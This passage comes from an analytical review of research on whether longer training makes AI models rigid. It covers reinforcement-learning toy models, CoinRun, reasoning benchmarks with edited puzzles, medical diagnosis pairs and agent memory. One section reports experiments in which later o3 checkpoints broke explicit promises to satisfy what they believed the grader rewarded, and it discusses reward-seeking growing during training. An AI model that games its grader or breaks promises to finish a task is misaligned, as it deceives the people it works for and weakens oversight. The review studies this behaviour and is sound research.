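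Chen and colleagues prove that, if training goes on forever, the weights eventually outweigh the preference for action 1 and the policy chooses correctly in both contexts. The preference never disappears, however. If the first context makes up 80 per cent of training, the odds of a correct choice end up about four times as high there as in the second. When they simulated this 80:20 mixture, the policy still favoured action 1 in both contexts after 800,000 updates.

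The result is different if training includes weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling the network's adjustable numbers towards zero. Chen and colleagues use it to represent a network with limited capacity. They trained 11 policies, varying the share of the first context from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Those trained on mixtures between 40:60 and 60:40 used the context. Those trained on 70:30 or more lopsided mixtures strongly favoured the same action in both contexts, and more training would not have helped. At 70:30, always choosing action 1 earns 0.54 on average, while a perfect policy earns 0.6, so the policy has fairly little to gain from using the context.

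This is a promising explanation of how a routine could override a visible cue. Norman, too, drove home far more often than he drove to the fish store. However, the proof covers a policy with only four adjustable numbers, and shows only that unbalanced practice *can* have this effect. Its support for the strength claim is also mixed, because in the version without weight decay, training first creates the wrong preference and then very slowly overcomes it.

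### Levels, coins and early experience

Researchers had already seen in computer games how much variety in training matters. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. They trained agents for the same number of steps on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. Agents trained on few levels did well on those and much worse on new ones. The length of training can't explain the difference, but agents with fewer levels also repeated each one more often, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of too little variety from that of too much repetition.

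CoinRun later provided a well-known example of a policy that keeps to its routine. Agents were rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, agents often ran straight past it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as having learned to run rightwards through the level instead of collecting the coin.

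This looks like a capture error, but the agents may never have learned to go for the coin, since running to the end had always been enough to reach it. Agents ran past the coin much less often when a small proportion of the training levels had it in a random place. That comparison varied the content of training, not its length, so it doesn't show whether longer training on the original levels would have made the agents more likely to ignore the coin.

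In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues reported a "primacy bias", in which agents that trained too heavily on their earliest experience learned poorly from what came later. A fresh agent could learn from the same later data, so the data wasn't the problem. Periodically resetting part of the network helped. This is close to the claim that longer training makes a policy harder to change, except that the harm came from many updates on very little experience. Longer training that keeps adding new experience may not have the same effect.

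In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that networks trained on a long sequence of different tasks can gradually become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Variety alone therefore doesn't keep a network able to learn. These networks had lost some of their general ability to learn, which is different from being stuck in one routine.

Developers of language models often train a model to imitate good examples before reinforcement learning begins. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed that too much imitation "often rigidifies exploration" during reinforcement learning. They weighted imitation heavily at first and reduced the weight as training went on.

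### Reasoning models that lose solutions

Some experiments on reasoning models come closer to testing the strength claim because they follow the same model through training. They measure pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. Suppose one model has a 30 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves six problems out of ten and never solves the other four. The second is twice as good on a single attempt. But with ten attempts, the first solves about 97 per cent of the problems and the second still solves 60 per cent. When training moves a model from the first pattern towards the second, researchers call the loss coverage shrinkage.

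Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained two small language models to find a path through a star-shaped graph. In one version, the example solutions started from the centre, where the path forked. A model could have found the right branch by searching the graph, but the examples showed only the successful path. In the other, the same solutions ran backwards from the target, so there was no branch to choose.

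With the backward solutions, both models soon scored nearly perfectly for any number of attempts, and longer training did not lower their scores. With the forward solutions, they improved steadily on single attempts, but their success over many attempts rose and then fell as training continued. They also became very confident at the fork, even when they took the wrong branch. Nguyen and colleagues found the same contrast with reinforcement learning.

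This experiment varied both the length and the content of training. Longer training reduced coverage only when the data did not show the reasons for a choice.

A second experiment used school-level mathematics problems, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in computer code. Success over many attempts eventually fell sharply when each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, but only slightly when each appeared with both, even though the overall mix was the same. Hardwick's participants also formed habits even though they practised their letters in a mixed order. Variety across a course of practice may do little good if each cue still has only one response.

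Training seems to have suppressed the lost solutions without erasing them. Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the coverage by making the model vary the first words of its answers, without further training.

The results show that longer training can leave a model with fewer alternatives when its first idea fails, but this loss of coverage isn't the same as a capture error. The test problems were of the same kind as the practised ones, so the model's usual approach was often right, and a person who wanted a single answer would be better off with the later checkpoint. The results don't show that the model will apply a familiar solution to a problem that has changed. Researchers have tested for that with altered versions of well-known problems.

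### When more training brings solutions back

Other researchers have found that prolonged reinforcement learning gives models new solutions. Yao and colleagues argue that both results are right, but at different stages of training.

Their explanation requires at least three actions. Suppose a policy chooses a good action and a poor one about equally often, and the best action only once in a thousand tries. The reward is 0.8 for the good action, 0.2 for the poor one and 1 for the best. Each action has a score that determines how often the policy chooses it. Under the rule that Yao and colleagues derived, the good action's score initially rises about 300 times as fast as the best action's, because the policy tries the good action so much more often. During this stage the good action becomes a routine, and the best one may become even rarer.

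Once the policy almost always chooses the good action, that action earns no more than the average and stops gaining. The best action still earns more than the average whenever the policy happens to try it, so its chance begins to rise at the expense of the routine. A developer who stopped early would see a policy that had narrowed, while one who continued might see it widen again. (These numbers are invented.)

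The policy can recover only if the best action still appears occasionally in its training samples, because otherwise it can't learn that the action is better. Yao and colleagues therefore also tested a method that trains only on answers that score below their group's average, which makes the model less likely to repeat them without directly reinforcing the successful ones. This method gave competitive results and kept most of the original model's diversity.

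Other studies also suggest that reinforcement learning often changes how models choose among approaches they already have. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training changed how often models used different reasoning patterns, while the success rate of each pattern stayed fairly stable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the changes inside models were small and gradual, and mostly affected features related to the format of answers. Adjusting those features directly, without reinforcement learning, recovered about 80 per cent of the improvement.

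If training mostly changes how often a model uses each approach, its old alternatives should usually still be there, as Nguyen and colleagues found. But a model can also improve by relying on a shortcut. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* covers two kinds of problem, scheduling activities and finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. Reinforcement learning raised scores on both, but often by strengthening superficial rules of thumb that could fail when a problem changes.

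### Agents in unfamiliar environments

A language model can also learn to act in an environment, for example by shopping on a website or exploring a simulated house. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of two sizes in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100.

| Environment used for training | Smaller model, same environment | Smaller model, average of the other four | Larger model, same environment | Larger model, average of the other four |
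|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Questions with a search engine | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Simulated household | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training usually helped a little in unfamiliar environments. Of the 40 scores in environments that a model hadn't trained in, 28 rose and 12 fell. The worst fall was in the online shop, where the score of the larger model trained in the grid world dropped from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world gives the agent a list of valid actions at each step and the shop doesn't, so the model might have come to depend on the list. But the smaller model had the same training, and its score in the shop rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Both this explanation and one based on the practised routine would have to account for that difference.

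A model's performance might fall sharply because a routine had taken over, because it had lost some general ability, or because its answers no longer had the right format. To find out whether a routine was the cause, a researcher would have to check the model's actions for moves from the grid world used where they didn't belong.

Agents coped much better with changes within one environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. When Xi and colleagues trained agents in several environments in turn, the agents learned the new environments well and forgot little about the old ones, so the earlier training had not made them hard to retrain, at least in that experiment. Training in a mixture of environments gave good results across all of them.

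Broader training also helped robots. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) took policies that could already attempt many tasks and trained them further on different numbers of tasks. With enough variety, the policies also improved on tasks that weren't part of this training.

Improvement depended on the method. One method trained the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. Others used a critic, a separate network that learns to estimate how well each action will turn out. As the number of tasks rose, the methods with a critic prevented forgetting and improved performance on new tasks much more than imitation did. The kind of variety also mattered. Korniak and colleagues found that the training tasks had to require very different solution strategies, which fits the idea that varied scenery is not enough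 if the same response always works.

Chen and colleagues went further and made a fixed response useless. In their version of the game FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid with holes by choosing among four unlabelled actions. Each new environment shuffles which action moves the agent up, down, left or right. The agent plays several games in the same environment and writes itself notes between them.

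Before training, the language model won 18 per cent of first games and 28 per cent of fourth games. After training, it won about 45 per cent and 76 per cent. Its gain from experience within an environment therefore rose from 10 percentage points to about 31. As in Shiffrin and Schneider's varied mapping, which never produced automatic detection, the model couldn't rely on a fixed meaning for each choice. It still got better at finding out what each choice meant and using the answer. Its performance also improved somewhat in other kinds of environment.

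### Later checkpoints that side with the grader

Training can also strengthen a motive. Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In this kind of training, an automatic grader scores the model's outputs. The researchers asked whether later checkpoints were more likely to do what the model believed the grader rewarded when someone wanted something different.

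The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
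|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. The influence of the grader's supposed preferences tended to grow during training, while the influence of other people's preferences changed comparatively little.

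This is good evidence that a tendency grew as training continued, but the tendency was not a routine. Changing the late checkpoint's belief about the grader almost eliminated its promise-breaking, whereas a simple habit of breaking promises to finish tasks should have persisted whichever documents the model had read. In that respect the late checkpoint was much easier to move than the early one. The goal of satisfying the grader seems to have become stronger, and that goal can lead to opposite actions depending on what the model believes. Haith and Krakauer made a similar distinction between a driver's goal of stopping at a red light and the foot movement that achieves it.

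Adding exceptions to training can weaken a routine, because the routine then earns less reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against a model that tries to please its grader. Such a model can score well on every exception if it correctly predicts what the grader wants.

The effect may not occur in every model. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a project for a training course and used a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the effect being an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

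In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) offer an explanation of how training can strengthen a tendency nobody meant to reward. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, a trait can become more common if outputs that show it tend to earn more reward. For example, if correct answers happen to be longer, rewarding them may make a model wordier. Their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in language models trained with GRPO. The same process could strengthen either a routine or a motive, so we can't infer from it which to expect.

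To find out, researchers would have to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), present a mathematical framework for doing this. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Running to the right works only in games where the coin is on the right, but working out what the grader wants could help in almost any graded task.

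If this is correct, broader training could make a policy depend less on particular routines and aim more at satisfying its grader. The o3 experiment doesn't test that prediction, because it compared earlier and later checkpoints of a single run. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on a few kinds of task and others on many. It would then measure how often the copies repeat an old response where it no longer works, and how closely their behaviour follows their beliefs about the grader.

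## 2023 to 2026: language models that solve the familiar problem instead of the one given

Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle has been in print for centuries, so it probably appears many times in a language model's training data. The solver has to work out how many rabbits there will be if a pair breeds every month and their young soon breed too. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models a version in which the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. One reasoning model interpreted this condition as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence anyway.

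A model that fails one edited puzzle might just be bad at such puzzles in general. Researchers therefore pair a well-known problem with an edited version that looks almost the same but has a different answer. If a model solves the original, it can presumably read the question and do the arithmetic, so the edited version is a conflict test, like Luchins's last water-jar problem.

A model can fail the edited problem in two ways, and only one looks like capture. Suppose the original answer is 20 and the edited answer is 25. A model that answers 20 has probably solved the familiar problem, while one that answers 31 has made some other error, perhaps because the edit made the problem harder. Some studies count both as failures, so they overstate how often models solved the familiar problem instead.

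The first attempts to find an Einstellung effect in language models stayed closer to the human experiments. In 2023 Saeid Alavi Naeini and colleagues used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect* and concluded that red herrings fixated the models. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, followed Luchins's order of practice. They gave models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which need several additions, before sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel. The earlier examples mostly improved accuracy and didn't change the number of steps the models took. But there were only six problems of each kind, so a rise from 50 to 66 per cent meant one more correct answer. Examples in a prompt are more like a few minutes of practice, whereas the paired tests rely on what a model learned in training.

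### A score for runs that understood the question

Jang and colleagues' test set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 edited problems: 34 from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, 50 from the MATH500 collection, and 80 puzzles. For the mathematics problems, one language model proposed five unusual conditions for each original, another filtered them, and a person checked those that remained. Only 34 of the 450 edited AIME problems passed. Most of the puzzles are classics that the researchers made trivial. In one, the solver must measure three gallons of water with several jugs, one of which holds exactly three gallons.

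The researchers wanted to separate models that miss a condition from models that notice it and ignore it. They had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judge whether the writer had taken in the condition. Their main score leaves out the runs that fail this check:

score = correct runs that understood the condition / all runs that understood the condition

If a model understands the condition in 12 of 16 runs and gets nine of those right, it scores 75 per cent, even if it gets the other four runs wrong.

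On the edited AIME problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 59.1 per cent. QwQ-32B, a related model of the same size trained to reason at length, scored 49.2. The error ranges are wide, from 51.3 to 66.9 for the chat model and from 42.4 to 56.0 for the reasoning model, so the gap is weak evidence that training in long reasoning makes a model more rigid. The overlap between the ranges doesn't prove that the models are equally good, either. The ranges are about as wide as one would expect from standard errors with only 34 problems. If they are standard errors, the gap of 9.9 points is slightly smaller than its own standard error of about 10.3 and could easily be due to chance. Both models answered the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison might give a clearer result.

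The score also seems to favour models that write little. The first 15 paragraphs may cover all of a short answer, so the judge sees the solution as well as the reading of the question, and is more likely to approve if the solution is correct. For a reasoning model, 15 paragraphs cover only the start of the output. On the AIME problems, the gap in plain accuracy is smaller, at 45.8 per cent against 42.5. On the puzzles, the chat model and QwQ-32B have similar main scores (40.9 and 39.1), but QwQ-32B got 38.4 per cent of all its runs right, against 30.2 per cent for the chat model.

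Some of the official answers are wrong too. One of the six edited mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues print as examples asks for every *x* that satisfies (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2. The official answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is right. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*)/(*ghi*), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The official answer is 1/36, but 1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4 = 6, and dividing by 7 × 8 × 9 gives 1/84, which is smaller. A model that solved either problem correctly would be marked wrong.

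### Longer thinking with the same weights

The gaps are larger for Qwen3-235B, which can either answer directly or think first. With thinking on, its score fell from 46.2 to 24.1 per cent on the edited AIME problems and from 74.2 to 38.5 per cent on the puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has both modes. Thinking made almost no difference to its score on the AIME problems (57.8 and 57.0) but lowered its score on the puzzles by 14 points.

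These comparisons are cleaner than the one between two different Qwen models, but they can't show the effect of the amount of training. The model has the same weights in both modes, so the familiar solution is equally well practised in both. The modes differ in how much the model writes before it answers.

Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and edited problems. When the final answer was wrong, the reasoning became more similar to the original problem's solution as it went on. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) raised its score on edited AIME problems from 33.3 to 53.7 per cent, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75.4 to 31.1 per cent.

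This is the reverse of what Hardwick and colleagues found in people, who suppressed the old response if they had a little more time. Perhaps writing more gives a language model more chances to return to the familiar problem. But many of the edits made the problem much easier. A model that reasons only briefly will do well on an easy question and badly on a real competition problem, whether or not habit is involved. And OpenAI's o4-mini did worst on the edited mathematics problems at its lowest setting for reasoning effort, so longer reasoning doesn't always hurt.

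### Cars that never meet

For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 people collect simple puzzles from the internet, many meant for children, and change a phrase or so in each. The resulting benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 215 pairs of original and edited puzzles in Chinese, 158 with text only and 57 with a picture. In one original, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

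The table gives scores out of 100 on the text problems for five of the models.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, with an instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 13.2 | 13.5 |

The edits lowered scores by an average of 52 points across all the models. Yan and colleagues call this recitation, meaning that the model repeats a solution it has learned instead of working one out.

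A model might also assume that the user has made a typing error, which is often a sensible guess. To test this, the researchers told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal meaning. This helped some models, but scores on the edited problems were still 47 points lower on average than scores on the original ones. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 81.9 to 44.4. Models often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

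Two features of the test widen the gap. Yan and colleagues picked originals that leading models could already solve, so scores on the originals were bound to be high. Also, 32 of the 158 edited text problems have no solution, and a model may fail these because it has learned always to give an answer, not because it remembers the original. But even if DeepSeek-R1 had solved all 32 originals and failed all 32 edited versions, those problems would account for only 20 points of its 64-point fall.

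Models that did better on the original text problems also tended to do better on the edited ones (a correlation of about 0.72), much like the stronger players in the chess studies.

The pattern reverses on the picture problems. GPT-4.5 scored 91 on the originals and 18 on the edited versions, while Amazon's Nova Pro scored 60 and 52. Across the 17 results that Yan and colleagues list, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.82, but three OpenAI models account for much of it. These results don't establish that the best models are the most rigid, although a model that knows a famous optical illusion may give the textbook answer without checking the picture.

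A more mundane explanation may be that the models can't tell the original problems from the edited ones. In the paper's example of a picture problem, the question has a yes-or-no answer and the edit reverses it. On such questions, a model that can't tell the two versions apart will give the same answer to both, so its two scores must add up to 100. The average sum here is 101. A high score on the originals may therefore show mainly that a model knows what people usually say about these pictures.

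### Two diagnoses for almost the same patient

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that counts only returns to the old answer. Its 5,383 pairs of patient histories cover 49 diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker with a family history of collapsed lung has sudden stabbing chest pain and shortness of breath. In the first version, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the expected diagnosis is another. In the second, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which suggests that a clot has now reached his lung. The two histories are otherwise identical.

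The measure, which the researchers call the bias trap rate, is

bias trap rate = pairs with the first case right and the same diagnosis repeated / pairs with the first case right

The table gives results for six of the models. The last two columns follow from the accuracy figures that Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | First case right | Repeated the old diagnosis (bias trap rate) | Found the new diagnosis | Gave another wrong diagnosis |
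|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 54.2% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 28% | 29% |

All six models repeated the old diagnosis more often than they found the new one. In more than 35 per cent of the GPT-5 errors that the researchers examined, the model's written reasoning left out the decisive evidence. Faulty cases are unlikely to explain many of the models' errors, since four doctors reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96 per cent.

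However, Chen and colleagues had selected cases in which the right diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable in the source data. Suppose a model can't really tell a collapsed lung from a clot in such cases but slightly favours a collapsed lung. That preference will make it get the first case right and the second wrong. The trap rate includes only pairs with a correct first diagnosis, so it selects the pairs in which the model favoured that diagnosis anyway. Some of the trapped answers may therefore come from difficulty telling two diseases apart rather than from habit.

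### Are stronger models more easily trapped?

Chen and colleagues think the best models are especially vulnerable, an effect they call "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They argue that a larger model learns the usual patterns so well that it becomes overconfident and has trouble giving up its first idea. This argument is close to the strength claim.

The paper's table gives this claim mixed support. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate of the ten general-purpose models on the first cases, and both had trap rates above 50 per cent. Across the ten models, accuracy and trap rate have a correlation of about 0.76. Without those two models it drops to about 0.42, though eight models are too few for a firm conclusion. A leaning towards the usual diagnosis would also raise both figures, so the correlation doesn't show that better medical reasoning makes a model easier to trap.

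The Qwen3 models are a better test of size, and they contradict the claim. The smallest had a trap rate of 54.2 per cent, and the largest, with almost 17 times as many parameters, had 43.3. But the largest was hardly better at finding the new diagnosis, and mostly replaced the old diagnosis with a different wrong one. In a family of medical models called Lingshu, the trap rate rose instead, from 36.7 per cent for the small model to 54.2 for the larger one, though the small one got only 15 per cent of the first cases right. Chen and colleagues report no meaningful correlation between size and robustness.

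Each rate also covers a different set of pairs, because the models solved different first cases. A fairer comparison of two models would use only the pairs whose first case both models solved.

The clearest counterexample is the researchers' own system, which makes Qwen3-32B look for evidence for and against each diagnosis. It got 69.5 per cent of the first cases right, more than any other system, and had the lowest trap rate, 33.8 per cent. It had also learned from 853 cases in a matching training set, with corrections from GPT-5, so like the chess masters it had practised on material where the obvious answer could be wrong.

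### Newer models and unmeasured practice

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) covers newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and concludes that they respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires. But all nine models in the experiment answered without extended thinking, and the ReasoningTrap results show how much that setting can matter. The leading companies have since released stronger models, so none of these studies can show how often the best models of late 2026 make such errors.

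A model can also keep an answer that it has never practised, so failure to revise an answer isn't by itself evidence of a well-learned routine. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models general rules about things with invented names, such as "Kitylu", which no model can have practised, and then added new facts one at a time. Nearly all of the models handled facts that supported their current conclusion better than facts that overturned it. Several correctly identified a new fact as weakening the conclusion but still kept the conclusion.

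Recent context can have a similar effect. On five programming problems in *Pigeonholing* (2026), none of Claude 4.6's 250 attempts matched a particular human solution when the model hadn't been shown it. In five-turn conversations that supplied the solution, 213 attempts matched it. The model's weights hadn't changed, so additional training can't have been the cause. The result is an AI counterpart to Norman's example of the card player at the copying machine.

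Comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because models from different companies differ in size, data and training methods. A reasoning model has usually had more training than the chat model it came from, but on different tasks, and it writes far more before answering. Doubling a model's training needn't give it more practice on a particular puzzle, such as the one about rabbits.

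Jang and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison when they tested five models that other groups had made by training Qwen2.5-7B further, mostly with reinforcement learning. On the edited AIME problems, all five scored between 47 and 59 per cent, below the original model's 63. But most of these scores have margins of error of around seven points, and each group trained its model differently. Two reasoning models made from the larger Qwen2.5-32B had higher plain accuracy on the edited problems than the model they came from. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish which part of the training makes models rigid.

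A better test would compare checkpoints of a single model, or copies of one model whose training data contained the original rabbit puzzle ten, 100 or 1,000 times, with everything else the same. An easier method would be to compare famous puzzles with obscure ones of similar difficulty in the same model. If practice is the cause, editing a puzzle should reduce the model's accuracy more when the puzzle is famous.

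### Agents that turn reasoning into scripts

Developers can give an AI agent something like a habit without training the model. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, had four language models translate 42 ordinary questions into database queries, three times each. Depending on the model, the three queries differed for 38 to 74 per cent of the questions. Many of these differences must have been harmless, since all three queries were correct for at least 76 per cent of the questions. But the models that reported their reasoning separately used over 95 per cent of their output to work out a plan they had already produced before.

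Weber and Taneja therefore saved each plan as a script with blanks for details such as a customer's name. For each new question, a guard checks whether one of the scripts fits. If none does, the agent reasons as usual.

The guard does the job of the check, but it doesn't race against a routine, because no script can start until the guard has finished. A script runs the same way the first time and the thousandth, so it doesn't grow stronger with use and the strength claim can't be true of it. Errors can come from the guard's decision about whether to run the script.

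The first guard matched exact phrases and rejected all 40 rephrased versions of questions it should have accepted. A second guard, which used a small language model, accepted 39 of the 40, and one of those (2.6 per cent) got a wrong answer. For a question about "product-category support tickets", the guard selected the right script but entered the category as "product-category" instead of "product", so the database returned 0 instead of 19.

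The researchers then wrote 80 questions to probe the limits of the scripts. The guard accepted 50, and 13 of those (26 per cent) got wrong answers. In nine of the 13, the guard had again picked the right script but filled in a detail wrongly, sometimes only in its capitalisation. Reason's diarists made similar errors when they did the right thing to the wrong object. The other four errors at most resemble capture. In a later test with other scripts, the guard chose the right script in all 456 decisions, and all 51 of its errors were wrong details.

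Errors closer to capture appeared when Weber and Taneja increased the number of scripts from five to 30. The guard still handled questions that had scripts correctly, but it sometimes matched a question that had no script to a similar-looking script. This happened in 18.8 per cent of attempts when the collection had at least 20 scripts, including a similar one. It never happened in 66 attempts with a similar script in a smaller collection, or in 154 attempts with a large collection and no similar script. Similar cues matter here, as in Norman and Shallice's model, but the risk of error grew with the number of routines, not with how often any one of them was used.

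The user of a script may not notice an error, because the wrong answer can be a plausible number and the script will return it every time. The main safety test Weber and Taneja propose for new scripts would have missed 11 of the 13 errors, because it records which tools a script uses but not the values it passes to them.

Their second experiment may show one kind of error replacing another. A guard had to decide whether to look up a document before answering a question. At first it searched too often but never skipped a necessary search. As it learned from 200 past cases, its total error rate fell from 38.2 to 23.7 per cent. It made far fewer unnecessary searches, but it skipped a necessary one for 7.1 per cent of the questions. Weber and Taneja don't claim this increase as a real effect, because identical runs could differ by almost 12 points. Still, skipped necessary searches, the more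 serious error, appeared in all six runs.

### Errors that return from memory

Other agents write their own rules as they work. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied agents that keep notes between tasks while the underlying model stays fixed. These notes can be records of what the agent did, general rules it infers from those records, or both.

An agent can relearn a wrong rule after the rule is deleted. When the agent follows the rule, its record of the task includes the wrong action, and it can later infer the same rule from that record. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They proposed an agent that keeps its records but writes rules only for the current task, then discards the rules.

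In a simulated household, an agent using the model Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7 per cent of new tasks when it discarded its rules and 26.7 per cent when it kept them. A simple agent with no memory completed 29.3 per cent. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was much better at these tasks, discarding the rules made little difference (96.0 per cent against 92.7).

This is good evidence that keeping rules can do harm, but weaker evidence that errors in old rules lead to errors in new ones. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, in one case by 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve some rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make them and their descendants look harmful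 even if they were correct. The researchers say the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

They also gave an agent correct rules, wrong rules or no rules for the same 30 tasks. It completed 40 per cent of them with correct rules, 20 per cent with wrong rules and 23 per cent with none. With wrong rules it completed only about one task fewer than with none, although the experiment didn't let errors build up over time.

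An agent that follows a wrong rule makes something like a rule-based mistake. The error is closer to capture if the rule was right for earlier tasks and the agent applies it to a task with different conditions. A short rule can easily lose the details that show where it applies, while a full record keeps them. That may be why agents that stored only records had an average success rate of 53.5 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent for agents that stored only rules. To test this explanation, researchers could let an agent use a rule successfully 10, 100 or 1,000 times before giving it a task where the rule fails.
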